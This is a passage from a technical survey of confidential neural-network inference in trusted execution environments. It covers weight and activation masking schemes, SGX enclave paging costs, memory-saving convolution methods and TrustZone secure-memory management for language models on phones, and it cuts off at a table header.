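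To avoid the repeated preparation, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, build each mask by adding a few secretly chosen columns of a fixed public matrix G. They compute W · G once, and unmasking then requires only the sum of the matching columns of that product. For a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix, the trusted side's online work, including a check on the result, took 7.27 milliseconds, compared with 135.12 milliseconds for the multiplication itself.

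The masks are no longer perfectly random, and their secrecy rests on a standard cryptographic assumption. Merbaum and colleagues also show that an earlier attempt at reusable preparation, *Slalom at the Carnival*, can leak information about the input. Their own method must store a product larger than the weights, which would be hard to fit into a phone's secure memory.

### Disguising the weights as well

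Slalom and Maverick both expose the weights to the untrusted machine. That suits a cloud customer who wants to hide a photo or a prompt from the server's operator, but not a company that ships its model to customers' devices and needs to hide the weights.

Sun and colleagues therefore disguise both weights and activations in ShadowNet. For a convolution with 64 kernels, they generate 12 random kernels. They multiply each real kernel w by its own secret number λ and add one of the random kernels f. The device receives all 76 kernels in shuffled order. The normal world runs every one of them on the layer's input x, and the trusted application recovers each real channel:

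> real output = (output of the disguised kernel − output of f) ÷ λ

When 64 real kernels share 12 random ones, the normal world does only about 19% more arithmetic and returns 19% more output to the secure world. Using a separate random kernel for each real one would double both the arithmetic and the output.

Activations need masks because an attacker who saw a layer's true inputs and outputs could solve for its weights. ShadowNet adds a new random mask to the input of each linear layer and subtracts a precomputed term from the output, as Slalom does, but uses ordinary decimal arithmetic instead of a finite field. Only the network's first input and final output go unmasked, since the user knows them anyway.

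Sun and colleagues measured the overhead on a HiKey960 board against the same models running unprotected on its processor.

| Model | Original weights | Masks and other secure-world weights | Time added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNets | 17 MB | 37 MB | 284 ms | 183% |
| ResNet-44 | 2.4 MB | 3.3 MB | 51 ms | 221% |
| MiniVGG | 20 MB | 2 MB | 48 ms | 178% |
| AlexNet | 242 MB | 5 MB | 137 ms | 61% |

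The amount of mask data depends on the number of activations, not the number of weights. AlexNet is by far the largest model in the table, but most of its weights are in fully connected layers, which output few values. MobileNets is less than a tenth of AlexNet's size but needs seven times as much mask data.

ShadowNet loads both the masks and the unmasking terms for each inference. For MobileNets, loading this 37 MB takes around 200 milliseconds, or 70% of the added time. For ResNet-44, loading 3.3 MB takes around 18 milliseconds. Both rates are roughly 185 MB per second, which is very slow for a memory copy, so decryption or reading from storage may be the bottleneck. Generating the masks from a seed inside the secure world, as Slalom does, would roughly halve the data to load but require some extra computation.

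The trusted application's own calculations take another 81 milliseconds for MobileNets. An early version took 1,500 milliseconds, mostly because OP-TEE has no mathematics library and the replacement square-root routine was slow. Using the processor's vector instructions for square roots cut the time to 300 milliseconds, and most of the remaining improvement came from better memory access and preloaded weights.

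A GPU helped very little, saving 10 to 38 milliseconds on three of the models and slowing ResNet-44 by 9 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues blame this on the modest speed of the board's GPU and on GPU jobs having to be set up repeatedly as execution moves back and forth between the two worlds.

For larger models, the masks also become a memory problem. Xiong et al. report in *LoRO* that giving each layer of a language model its own mask takes gigabytes of secure memory. They reduce this to tens of megabytes by building all the masks from a few shared factors.

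ShadowNet's weight disguise is weak because the 76 kernels that the device receives include the random ones. An attacker can subtract one kernel from another until the result resembles a kernel in a public pre-trained model. *GroupCover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies a common weakness in the randomness of existing disguises that lets an attacker recover about 97% of a secret model. A company that uses ShadowNet could therefore have its model stolen despite running inference three times slower to protect it.

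### Cheaper exchanges

GroupCover mixes the weights more thoroughly so that they hide one another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 19% over the unprotected model, but the two worlds still exchange data at every linear layer. *TensorShield* (2025) divides GroupCover's running time into calculation, communication, masking, and undoing the mixing of the weights. An unprotected model would need only the calculation.

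*TensorShield* saves time by protecting only the parts of a network that are most useful to someone stealing the model. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, it masks the inputs of two parts of the network and spends 52.6% less time on masking than GroupCover. On CIFAR-100, whose images are smaller still, it masks nothing, because running the critical parts inside the secure world is faster than masking them and sending them to the GPU. *Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025) also disguises only selected layers to reduce traffic between the secure world and the GPU.

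*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) keeps an exchange at every convolution but gives the secure world less to do. Its scheme, ConvShatter, subtracts the same secret mixture of a few random kernels from every real kernel in a layer. The GPU runs the altered kernels, the random ones and some decoys. The secure world then calculates the missing mixture once per layer and adds it to every channel. It also restores the channels' order and removes the mask on the input. The system fetches unmasking terms while the GPU is computing to hide some of the delay.

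ConvShatter reached 0.72 times the throughput of its baseline on average, and GroupCover reached 0.56 times. Per image, that means 39% and 79% more time. The figures come from a single network, AlexNet, on two collections of 32 × 32 images:

| Images | Baseline | GroupCover | ConvShatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7,975 per second | 4,560 per second | 5,860 per second |
| CIFAR-100 | 8,029 per second | 4,430 per second | 5,543 per second |

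The baseline is unclear because Zheng and colleagues label it "TEE-GPU" and describe it both as a pure TEE-GPU pipeline and as unprotected. If it includes exchanges with the secure world, these ratios understate the slowdown relative to a GPU working alone. The choice of baseline may also explain part of the gap between the 79% reported here for GroupCover and GroupCover's own figure of 19%, although the models and hardware may differ as well.

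The results also call for caution because the paper doesn't name the processor or the GPU, and its abstract still contains a note to replace a percentage with the real value. At 5,860 images per second, each image takes 171 microseconds, which suggests that the test ran images in batches, spreading the time for each switch over many images. The description of the masks is also inconsistent. The preparation step makes one mask with its unmasking terms, but the inference step draws a new mask for every input. Each new mask would need new unmasking terms, and the overhead breakdown has no entry for computing them.

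### Removing the exchange at every layer

*Amulet*, published in December 2025, lets only the input and the final output cross the boundary. It does so by choosing the disguises so that each layer's output already carries the mask that the next layer expects. Take a layer with input X and weights W. The enclave picks random matrices P, Q₀ and Q₁ and gives the GPU two disguised matrices:

> masked input = P · X · Q₀
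>
> disguised weights = Q₀⁻¹ · W · Q₁

When the GPU multiplies the masked input P · X · Q₀ by the masked weights Q₀⁻¹ · W · Q₁, Q₀ and Q₀⁻¹ cancel, leaving P · (X · W) · Q₁. The next layer's weights begin with Q₁⁻¹, so the GPU can continue without the enclave. Linear layers need no extra multiplications during inference.

ReLU is harder, because the matrices mix values together and ReLU has to treat each value separately. The GPU first converts the mask into a random shuffle combined with positive scaling factors. ReLU works correctly on shuffled values, and multiplying a number by a positive factor has the same effect before ReLU as after it. After applying ReLU, the GPU restores the original kind of mask.

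The scheme hides the values during the conversion by expanding each one into a small block of scaled copies. A ReLU layer normally needs only one comparison per value, but here it also needs four matrix multiplications and the steps that expand and shrink the data. This is still 1.5 to 3 times faster than sending the values to the enclave and back, although the advantage decreases as the activations grow.

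*Amulet* ran on a laptop with a Core i7-10870H processor, SGX and an RTX 2070s GPU, processing one input at a time. Its latency was 2.8 to 4.8 times that of the unprotected model on the same GPU. It was 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole network in the enclave, but this comparison covers only image networks because the language models were too large for the enclave. For the GPT-2 family, latency stayed at about 2.9 times the unprotected level from the smallest model to the largest.

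The disguised model takes up more of the normal world's memory. ResNet-18 grows by 32%, from 43 to 56 MB, but ResNet-50 almost triples, from 90 to 266 MB. Most of the growth comes from the matrices for the non-linear layers.

Those matrices also have to be new for every inference, so *Amulet* moves part of the boundary traffic earlier instead of eliminating it. Preparing them along with the input mask takes 6 milliseconds for ResNet-18 and 723 milliseconds for GPT-2-small, and the latency figures exclude this time. For comparison, the desktop in the TEESlice tests ran an unprotected ResNet-18 in about 3.5 milliseconds. A device can do this preparation while idle, but once the prepared masks run out, it can complete at most 1.4 GPT-2-small inferences per second, however fast its GPU is.

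## Paging when an Intel SGX enclave runs out of memory

All SGX enclaves on a processor share a fixed amount of secure memory called the enclave page cache (EPC), which the hardware manages in 4 KB pages. Early SGX processors reserved 128 MB, but the hardware uses some of it for the records that protect the rest. *SGXoMeter* (Mahhouk, Weichbrodt and Kapitza, 2021) puts the usable space at about 93 MiB on these processors and about 188 MiB on later models, which reserved 256 MB. According to Intel, 256 MB was the maximum before its third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors.

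Few image networks fit in 93 MiB. In *Occlumency*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2019) measured memory use of about 1 GB for VGG16, 260 MB for AlexNet, and slightly more than 90 MB even for GoogLeNet, which is light enough for phones. On Linux, an enclave can exceed the EPC by paging. Windows did not support this at the time, so none of these networks could run unmodified in an enclave there.

### What happens in a page fault

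A page fault occurs when a program reads or writes a page that is not in the EPC. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Regaining Lost Seconds*, describe how the processor and the operating system then fetch the page:

1. The processor saves the enclave's registers in secure memory, clears them and leaves the enclave.
2. The operating system looks for a free page in the EPC. If there is none, it chooses a victim, a page to remove.
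3. The EWB instruction encrypts the victim and moves it to ordinary memory.
4. The ELDU instruction copies the missing page into the EPC, decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it or substituted an older version.
5. The operating system marks the page as present. The ERESUME instruction restores the registers and re-enters the enclave, where the program repeats the access.

When a page fault occurs in an enclave, leaving the enclave takes about 10,000 cycles, loading the page 44,000 and re-entering another 10,000. The fault therefore takes 60,000 to 64,000 cycles, or about 16 microseconds at 4 GHz, which is three to seven times as long as an SGX call. A page fault outside an enclave takes about 2,000 cycles. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a simple program that read 1 GB of data in order ran about 46 times slower inside an enclave.

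Liu and colleagues tried to avoid some page faults by having the operating system guess which pages the program will need next and load them early. Neural network weights should suit this method, because a program usually reads them in order. But the hardware loads only one page at a time, and preloading removes only the time spent exiting and re-entering the enclave. For a program that does little but read new pages, even perfect guesses save less than a third of the time. On standard benchmark programs, the average gain was 11.4%.

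Orenbach and colleagues move the paging into the enclave. Their code keeps encrypted data in ordinary memory and decrypts pieces of it into the enclave without an exit. A database holding 512 MB ran 34 times slower than normal with SGX's own paging and 5 times slower with this method. The method increases the time to access data already in the enclave by up to 20%. Liu and colleagues object that it enlarges the code that must be trusted and takes up scarce secure memory.

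### Why neural networks page badly

Exceeding the EPC does not always slow a program dramatically. In *SGXGauge*, Kumar, Panda and Sarangi ran six ordinary programs in an enclave with 92 MB of usable memory. The programs took 2.0 times as long as unprotected versions when their data fitted in that memory and 3.4 times as long when it did not. Neural networks can slow down far more because of the order in which they use their data.

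Convolutions cause the worst paging. Most inference software turns a convolution into one large matrix multiplication, which processors perform efficiently. It first copies the patch of input under each kernel position into a new matrix. With 3 × 3 kernels, each input value appears in about nine patches, so the matrix is nine times the size of the input. In VGG16's second convolution, a 12.8 MB input becomes a 115.6 MB matrix.

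In *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments* (2021), Truong, Gallagher and colleagues studied this layer with Darknet, a small inference program written in C. Darknet computes one output channel at a time and reads the whole matrix for each. The matrix fills 28,224 pages, and Darknet reads it 64 times, once for each of the layer's kernels. If no page stays in the enclave's memory between reads, the enclave has to load about 1.81 million pages. Truong and colleagues counted 1.86 million evictions.

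An enclave with 112 MB caused as many evictions as one with 28 MB, because the matrix fitted in neither. By the end of each pass over the matrix, the operating system had evicted the pages from the beginning, which the program needed next. With 168 MB, the matrix fitted and evictions fell to about 30,000. A little extra memory can therefore remove almost all the paging if it lets the data fit, but can otherwise make no difference.

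Later convolutions have smaller matrices but more kernels. VGG16's sixth convolution needs a matrix a quarter as large and reads it four times as often, so it also caused about 1.8 million evictions in the 28 MB enclave. The same convolution caused fewer than 5,000 evictions in the 56 MB enclave, where the matrix fitted.

Fully connected layers use each weight only once per inference, so every page of weights has to enter the enclave once, whatever the order of computation. By the time the next input arrives, other data has replaced those pages, and the enclave has to load them again.

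VGG16's first fully connected layer has 392 MB of weights. The layer took 0.028 seconds to run outside the enclave and 1.131 seconds inside, where loading the weights took 1.102 seconds. There were about 100,000 page evictions at every enclave size from 28 MB to 168 MB.

These measurements also provide a check on how long a fault takes. In the smallest enclave, dividing the added time by the number of evictions gives about 9.4 microseconds per page for both the second convolution and the first fully connected layer. That is well below the 16 microseconds calculated above, perhaps because Truong and colleagues used a newer processor, a Xeon E-2288G.

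### Computing a convolution in bands

Truong and colleagues avoid the repeated loading by splitting each convolution into horizontal bands. Take an input that is 5 values high and 5 wide, with 6 channels, and a kernel of 3 × 3 × 6. The kernel fits in nine positions and covers 54 values in each, so the full matrix holds 9 × 54 = 486 values. But each row of the output depends on only three rows of the input:

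| Output row | Input rows needed | Values in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 162 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 162 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 162 |

The program builds the matrix for the first output row, applies every kernel to it and then reuses the same memory for the next row. This needs a third of the space. In VGG16's second convolution, the matrix for one output row takes about 0.5 MB and the layer's weights 0.15 MB, so both can stay in the enclave while all 64 kernels run. In the 28 MB enclave, evictions fell from 1.86 million to 8,270, and the layer's running time from 17.9 to 0.4 seconds.

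Each band needs all of the layer's weights, so the method works poorly when the weights are larger than the enclave. Lee and colleagues split convolutions by input channel instead. This divides the weights too, but each step adds a partial result to the whole output, so the method works poorly when the output is large. Truong and colleagues tested both methods on an enlarged VGG16. Avoiding heavy paging required at least 68 MB with bands alone and 50 MB with channels alone. Choosing the better method for each layer reduced this to 28 MB.

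For fully connected layers, the only remedy is to load less data. Truong and colleagues stored the weights as 16-bit numbers in the two smaller enclaves. This halved the loading time and left the model's accuracy unchanged at 70.4%. In the two larger enclaves, they used lossy compression, which discards some detail. Accuracy was 70.2% when the weights took up 5/32 of their original space, but fell to 26.7% at 2/32.

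The table shows the time for one VGG16 inference on Microsoft's cloud servers, averaged over 30 runs.

| Secure memory and processor cores | Outside the enclave | Unmodified, inside | Optimised, inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 MB, 1 core | 3.17 s | 84.64 s (26.7 times) | 3.47 s (1.09 times) |
| 56 MB, 2 cores | 1.86 s | 28.60 s (15.4 times) | 2.43 s (1.31 times) |
| 112 MB, 4 cores | 1.11 s | 11.26 s (10.1 times) | 1.87 s (1.68 times) |
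| 168 MB, 8 cores | 0.81 s | 4.38 s (5.4 times) | 1.67 s (2.06 times) |

The optimised version performs worst relative to the baseline in the largest enclave. Extra cores speed up arithmetic much more than weight loading. With eight cores, the three fully connected layers account for about 60% of the remaining gap.

The figure of 1.09 also understates the enclave's overhead. The baseline is unmodified Darknet, and the band method made some convolutions faster inside the enclave than they were outside. The second convolution took 0.40 seconds with bands inside the enclave and 0.55 seconds without them outside, probably because small bands make better use of the processor's cache. An unprotected program could use bands too, and compared with such a program, the enclave's overhead would be more than 9%.

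The results come mainly from VGG networks, which have unusually large layers. Truong and colleagues note that bands do not speed up layers that already fit in secure memory, as in ResNet.

### Streaming weights from ordinary memory

Lee and colleagues built *Occlumency* to protect the photos and other data that users send to a cloud server. They assume the model is public, so they keep its weights unencrypted in ordinary memory and copy each layer's weights into the enclave shortly before running that layer.

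The copies go into a ring buffer, a set of memory blocks that the program fills and empties in rotation. One thread copies the weights, a second checks them against stored hashes (short fingerprints of the data) and a third runs the layer, all at the same time on different blocks. If a layer is too large for one block, the program loads and computes it in pieces. *Occlumency* also deletes each activation after its last use and splits convolutions until the expanded matrix is smaller than 32 MB.

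On a desktop with a Core i7-7700 processor, ordinary SGX paging made inference an average of 6.4 times slower than outside the enclave across eight image networks. On average, *Occlumency* was 3.6 times faster than the paging version and had 72% more latency than the unprotected model. The added latency ranged from 22% for GoogLeNet to 113%, and was high for networks with large fully connected layers. Running the three threads in parallel reduced latency by 17.5%.

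A compressed model can still exceed the EPC. SqueezeNet's weights take up only 4.8 MB, but its working buffers need far more, so it exceeded the EPC and ran faster with *Occlumency*.

A company that wants to hide its model cannot use *Occlumency* as it stands, because anyone who controls the machine can read the weights. Lee and colleagues suggest using ordinary paging in that case. Another option is to encrypt the weights in ordinary memory and decrypt them inside the enclave. At the decryption speed that Orenbach and colleagues report, VGG16's 540 MB of weights would take about 0.7 seconds to decrypt on one 3.6 GHz core. Loading them through page faults at 64,000 cycles each would take about 2.3 seconds. Decryption could also overlap with computation, although the two would compete for processor cores.

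*Occlumency* checks the integrity of the weights with xxHash, a fast hash function that is not designed for security, so a determined attacker might be able to construct false weights that pass the check. A cryptographic hash would be safer but probably slower.

### Dividing a network between two enclaves

Splitting a network across two machines lets each part use its own machine's EPC. *Serdab* runs the first layers in an enclave on one desktop, encrypts the activation and sends it to an enclave on another desktop, which runs the rest. Both desktops had Core i7-9700K processors, and they were connected at 30 megabits per second.

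*Serdab* tested five models and found that splitting the network between two enclaves reduced the total computation time for a single video frame in four of them, compared with running the whole network in one enclave. Each enclave needed less memory and so spent less time paging. Parallel work cannot explain the gain, because the two halves ran one after the other. AlexNet, the largest model at 243 MB, gained the most, while SqueezeNet, the smallest, did not gain.

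Computation took from 1.1 seconds for SqueezeNet to 7.2 seconds for ResNet. Encryption and decryption added less than 2.5 milliseconds per frame, and sending the activation added 0.01 to 0.12 seconds. The transfer was short because the activations were small. A link of 30 megabits per second can send 450 KB in 0.12 seconds, but it would take 3.4 seconds to send the 12.8 MB activation after VGG16's first convolution.

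When frames arrive in a continuous stream, two enclaves working on different frames at the same time should at most double the throughput of one. For AlexNet and ResNet, the speed-up was 2.2 to 2.3 times, and reduced paging probably accounts for the excess.

Using two enclaves on the same processor would not bring this benefit, because they would share one EPC.

### Larger protected memory on servers

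Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable processors offered an EPC of up to 512 GB each, or 1 TB in a machine with two processors. Some fourth-generation models offer only 128 GB, which is still more than a thousand times the old limit. In 2019, Lee and colleagues had expected the EPC to grow to perhaps 256 MB but not much further.

The earlier hardware protected memory with a tree of checksums that took up space on the chip and was hard to enlarge. Intel replaced it with a simpler form of encryption, AES-XTS, which scales to much more memory but gives weaker protection. *SecScale* (2024) notes that the new design allows replay attacks, in which an attacker puts back an old copy of encrypted data. Gramine, a project that makes software for running ordinary programs in enclaves, explains that the attacker must tamper with the memory hardware to do this. This weakness matters more for a model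 on a customer's own server than for one in a guarded data centre, because the customer can open the machine.

TDX's virtual machines do not use the EPC, so its size limit does not apply to them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested SGX and TDX on recent Xeon servers, running Llama 2 language models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights entirely inside the secure world. SGX had the largest EPC available. Throughput was less than 10% lower and latency less than 20% higher than on the same processors without protection.

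Chrapek and colleagues kept latency below 200 milliseconds per token, roughly reading speed, for the models that fitted in the memory of one processor. Paging would have made this impossible on older hardware. At two bytes per weight, the smallest model takes up 14 GB, or 3.4 million pages, and the processor has to read nearly all of it for each token when it answers one request at a time. At 9.4 microseconds per page, loading them would take about 32 seconds per token.

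The low overheads apply to a single processor. When a model ran across two, TDX's overhead rose to 12–24%, and SGX's reached 230%. Data moving between the processors needs extra encryption, and the SGX software treats all the memory as one block, so it may put all the data in the memory attached to one processor and slow down the other. The 70-billion-parameter model did not fit in one processor's memory and missed the 200-millisecond target.

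Most of the remaining overhead on one processor comes from encrypting memory and, with TDX, from running in a virtual machine. Chrapek and colleagues still list paging as a possible source of overhead for SGX, because a server's owner can configure a smaller EPC or run several enclaves that compete for it.

Adding memory to a running enclave is also slow. *Adaptive and Efficient Dynamic Memory Management for Hardware Enclaves* (2025) reports that adding a page when an enclave first uses it takes about 30 microseconds, compared with 8 microseconds in an ordinary program. An inference program can largely avoid this delay by reserving its memory before the first request.

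### Where the old limit still applies

On a server with hundreds of gigabytes of EPC, VGG16 fits in the enclave many times over. The 26-fold slowdown that Truong and colleagues measured and the 6.4-fold slowdown in *Occlumency* therefore do not apply there, and *Serdab*'s second enclave provides no memory benefit. Comparisons of a split against a paging enclave, such as *Slalom*'s, overstate the advantage of splitting on such a server.

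The old limit still applies to desktops and laptops with SGX, and to older servers such as the Xeon E models that Truong and colleagues used. Intel dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors in the 11th and 12th generations, so they never got the large EPC. A company that ships a model to customers' PCs will therefore find either a small EPC or no SGX. The 10th-generation laptop processor in *Amulet*'s tests has a small EPC.

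Computing in bands and streaming weights remain useful on such machines. Both methods can also help on Arm devices that reserve only a few megabytes for TrustZone, and on servers that run many enclaves at once, because each model then takes up less of the shared EPC.

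## Fixed secure memory on Arm devices

TrustZone can protect gigabytes of memory, which early versions of SGX could not. However, Wang and colleagues, who built the TZ-LLM system for language models, explain that the memory controller covers only eight regions, each of which must be contiguous in physical memory. Ordinary operating systems allocate memory in scattered 4 KB pages, so a phone that has been running for a while rarely has a large free block. Manufacturers therefore reserve secure memory at boot, and other apps cannot use it even when it is idle.

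A large reservation can slow apps in the normal world considerably. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reserved 8 GB of a 16 GB development board's memory for a language model in the secure world. This cut the throughput of a PostgreSQL database in the normal world by 43%, from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. Phones also have little memory to spare. A OnePlus 12 with 16 GB was using 8.83 GB immediately after booting.

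Most reservations are far smaller. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 32 MB as typical for TrustZone. In 2019, Amacher and Schiavoni put the usual figure at 3 to 5 MB, and VanNostrand and colleagues had about 7 MB per trusted application in their build of OP-TEE. The figures probably differ partly because one covers the whole secure world and another covers a single application.

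The amount of secure memory given to each trusted application is usually fixed too. In *DarkneTZ*, the trusted application took up 11,408 KiB of secure memory regardless of how many layers it protected. Moving a layer back to the normal world therefore freed no secure memory for other trusted applications.

### Loading the model in pieces

The simplest way to fit a larger model is to load one layer at a time from its own encrypted file, so secure memory has to hold only the largest layer and the activations.

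Loading a network one layer at a time saves more memory when its weights are spread evenly across the layers. VGG16 has about 540 MB of weights, but one layer holds 392 MB of them, so loading it this way would save little more than a quarter of the memory.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE*, tried the method on a Raspberry Pi 3B with a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. They measured training, not inference, over ten passes through 3,000 images in batches of 100.

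| Version | Time | Average memory | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | 352 s | not given | not given |
| Secure world, whole network loaded | 400 s | 2.69 MB | 3.25 MB |
| Secure world, one layer at a time | 5,972 s | 1.67 MB | 4.51 MB |

Loading one layer at a time made training 15 times slower and increased peak memory. Each transfer needed a buffer at least as large as the layer, so the layer took up twice its normal space during the transfer. The method could also save little memory, because the first layer holds 95% of this network's weights. Liu and colleagues suggest moving each layer in smaller sections, which would shrink the buffer but require more calls to storage.

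These training times don't predict inference times well. Training also has to write changed layers back to storage, and writing took much longer than reading. But each load during training was used for 100 images, while a phone classifying a single photo would have to load every layer for that photo alone.

If one layer is still too large, the application can load a few neurons at a time. In a fully connected layer with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, loading ten neurons at a time reduces the weights in memory from 4 MB to 40 KB, although each group still needs all the activations from the previous layer. This is somewhat slower because the processor can't compute the whole layer as one matrix multiplication.

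The method gets much slower if the activations do not fit in secure memory either. The application then has to encrypt some of them, move them to the shared buffer, and bring them back for every group of neurons. In the example with 100 groups, if none of the activations could stay in secure memory, the application would have to decrypt 100,000 values instead of 1,000.

VanNostrand and colleagues also propose dividing the later layers into independent branches, so that each neuron depends on only part of the previous layer. If a layer of 1,000 neurons were split into four branches, each branch would have 250 × 250 weights, which take up 0.25 MB. This reduces both weights and activations, but the developer has to redesign and retrain the model. They did not build either of these finer divisions, so there are no measured times for them.

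### Reserving more memory at boot

Developers who build the secure operating system can also reserve more memory. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this on a Raspberry Pi 3B+ with 1 GB of memory. Its system, Smart-Zone, adds up the memory needed for a model's weights, its intermediate results and the secure operating system, and reserves that amount.

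| Model | Size of model | Secure memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44 MB | 144.5 MB |
| Darknet Reference | 28 MB | 93.6 MB |
| MobileNet | 17 MB | 133.1 MB |

All three models need far more than the 16 MB of secure memory that OP-TEE provided by default. MobileNet needs almost eight times its own size in memory, so compressing its weights would not help much.

The weights still have to reach secure memory through the shared buffer. A small buffer saves memory but requires more calls. For ResNet-18, Xie and colleagues fitted this curve to their measurements, with the buffer size x in units of 4 KB:

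> transfer time in seconds = 179.42 × x^(−0.82)

The paper recommends a 776 KB buffer, with a transfer time of 2.387 seconds. At that size, another 4 KB saves only about 10 milliseconds. This cut-off is based on experience, and it seems too strict for a board with 1 GB of memory, since the paper's curve shows that doubling the buffer would save another second.

Smart-Zone transfers the weights once and keeps them in secure memory. A design without enough secure memory to hold them has to repeat the transfer for every image. Repeating it would add 2.4 seconds per image, or about 13% of the 18.7 seconds Smart-Zone takes to run ResNet-18.

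Enlarging secure memory also slowed every call, because OP-TEE released and rebuilt the trusted application's page tables, which record where its memory is, each time the normal world called it. A call took 1.97 milliseconds with 16 MB of secure memory and 57.1 milliseconds with 500 MB. On that trend, a call would take about 17 milliseconds with the 144.5 MB that ResNet-18 needs, so a split with 50 calls per inference would add more than 0.8 seconds.

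Xie and colleagues changed OP-TEE to build the page tables when a session opens and keep them until it closes. A call then took 0.142 milliseconds at any memory size. VanNostrand and colleagues measured 75.1 microseconds per switch between worlds, or about 0.15 milliseconds for a round trip, so little avoidable delay remained in the call.

OP-TEE rebuilds the tables to prevent deadlocks when several threads compete for them. Xie and colleagues argue that a small device usually runs only one trusted application at a time. That is less likely on a phone, which may need its secure world for fingerprints and payments while a model is loaded.

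Smart-Zone, which shields the whole model, also ran ResNet-18 in 18.7 seconds, about a third of the 52.8 seconds taken by a split that shielded only the last layer. Better compiler settings alone cut Smart-Zone's main calculations from 55.9 to 17.8 seconds, and the split version probably ran without them, so the comparison does not show that shielding the whole model is faster.

The Raspberry Pi is also a weak test of memory protection. VanNostrand and colleagues note that the Raspberry Pi 3 Model B lacks the controller that separates secure from normal memory. If the 3B+ lacks it too, the timings are still useful, but no hardware protected the enlarged secure memory region.

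### Borrowing normal memory on a microcontroller

Microcontrollers have too little memory to reserve more for the secure world. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) uses a board with 64 KB of secure memory and 192 KB of normal memory. The paper's small ResNet takes up 76 KB, so it does not fit in the secure world even before counting activations and code.

They keep the model in normal memory and change that memory's status as needed, which secure software on these chips can do at run time:

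1. The secure world marks the inference code and the model as secure, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts the private layers.
2. When a request arrives, it turns off interrupts, marks the memory as normal and starts the inference code in the normal world.
3. When the code finishes, the secure world erases its temporary data and marks the memory as secure again.

The chip has a single core, so with interrupts off no other program can run and read the weights during step 2. The inference code never runs with the secure world's privileges, and a bug in it cannot expose the secure world's other secrets.

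Preparing the model took 76.57 milliseconds, a time that scales mostly with the size of the private layers. Each inference then took 1,161.76 milliseconds, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) more than without protection. An optional signed proof that the device ran the right model adds 230 milliseconds.

The overhead figure excludes the effect on the rest of the device. Interrupts are off for more than a second per inference, so the chip cannot respond promptly to a sensor or a radio message. That delay may be acceptable for a camera that classifies a picture occasionally, but not for a motor controller.

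### Growing secure memory on demand

A phone may have enough memory for a language model, but permanently reserving that memory for the secure world would leave too little for other apps. TZ-LLM therefore takes memory from the normal world when a request arrives and can return it afterwards.

The secure world can obtain memory at run time through Linux's Contiguous Memory Allocator, which sets aside a large block at boot. Ordinary apps can use the block as long as the kernel can move their data. When the secure world needs the space, the kernel copies each occupied page elsewhere, updates the page tables and hands over the block.

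Wang and colleagues first measured a simple version that carries out every step in turn. They used an Orange Pi 5 Plus board with 16 GB of memory and the 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B.

| Step before the model can start | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the inference software | 2.3 s |
| Allocate 8 GB of contiguous memory | 4.2 s |
| Load the encrypted weights from flash storage | 4.1 s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s |
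| Total, allowing for rounding | 11.6 s |

Reading a 512-token prompt then took 164 seconds on the CPU, so the cold start was a small part of the wait. The board's NPU made this phase, called prefill, 12.5 times faster, which brings it down to about 13 seconds. With the NPU, an 11.6-second cold start would almost double the time to first token.

TZ-LLM hides much of the cold start by overlapping it with prefill. A language model uses its weights in the same order every time, so the system can prepare them in advance. While the NPU works on one layer, the processor allocates memory for later layers and decrypts their weights, and the storage hardware loads more.

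Several of these jobs compete for the processor. TZ-LLM gives priority to any calculation that is ready to run, and otherwise to the memory or decryption job that the next calculation is waiting for. It also breaks allocation and decryption into short pieces, so a calculation need not wait for a long job to finish. Overlapping the jobs reduced the time to first token by up to 31.7%, and the shorter pieces reduced it by up to another 16.2%.

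The system avoids an extra copy by protecting memory in two stages. It obtains a block of normal memory, and the normal world loads the encrypted weights directly into it. The secure world then extends its region to include the block and decrypts the weights there.

To skip the 2.3 seconds of software start-up, TZ-LLM saves the initialised state in encrypted form and restores it for each request.

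It can also keep some weights in secure memory between requests. When other apps need space, it releases the weights of the last layers first, which keeps the remaining memory contiguous and retains the weights that the next request will need first. The time to first token falls roughly in line with the share of weights kept, until loading the rest takes no longer than the computation it overlaps with. Beyond that point, keeping more weights brings little benefit.

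TZ-LLM's method works less well for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. TZ-LLM cannot predict which weights a request will need, so it loads them all.

### Sharing the NPU between worlds

Phones normally assign the NPU to the normal world, where many apps use it. If each world had its own full driver, restarting the driver would take 32 milliseconds every time the NPU switched worlds. This would also add more than 60,000 lines of code to the secure world.

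Wang and colleagues leave most of the driver in the normal world, including the parts that schedule jobs and manage power. A secure driver of about 1,000 lines only starts jobs and handles their completion. For each secure job, it places an empty "shadow" job in the ordinary queue. When the shadow job's turn comes, the two drivers hand over the NPU:

1. The secure driver blocks the normal world's access to the NPU's controls and redirects its completion signals to the secure world.
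2. It waits for any unfinished normal job.
3. It gives the NPU access to secure memory and runs the secure job.
4. It returns the NPU to the normal world, whose driver removes the shadow job and continues with the queue.

The order matters. If the secure driver opened secure memory before the normal job had finished, that job could copy the weights out.

Switching the NPU and its protections between the secure and normal worlds took 1.6% to 2.7% of the time to first token and 2.3% to 5.7% of decoding time. When an image-recognition app and the language model used the NPU at the same time, sharing it between worlds slowed the app by at most 3.8% more than sharing it within the normal world did.

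### What TZ-LLM adds to the wait

The results cover four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights. The test board's memory was nearly full, which makes allocation slow.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Prompts | Time to first token |
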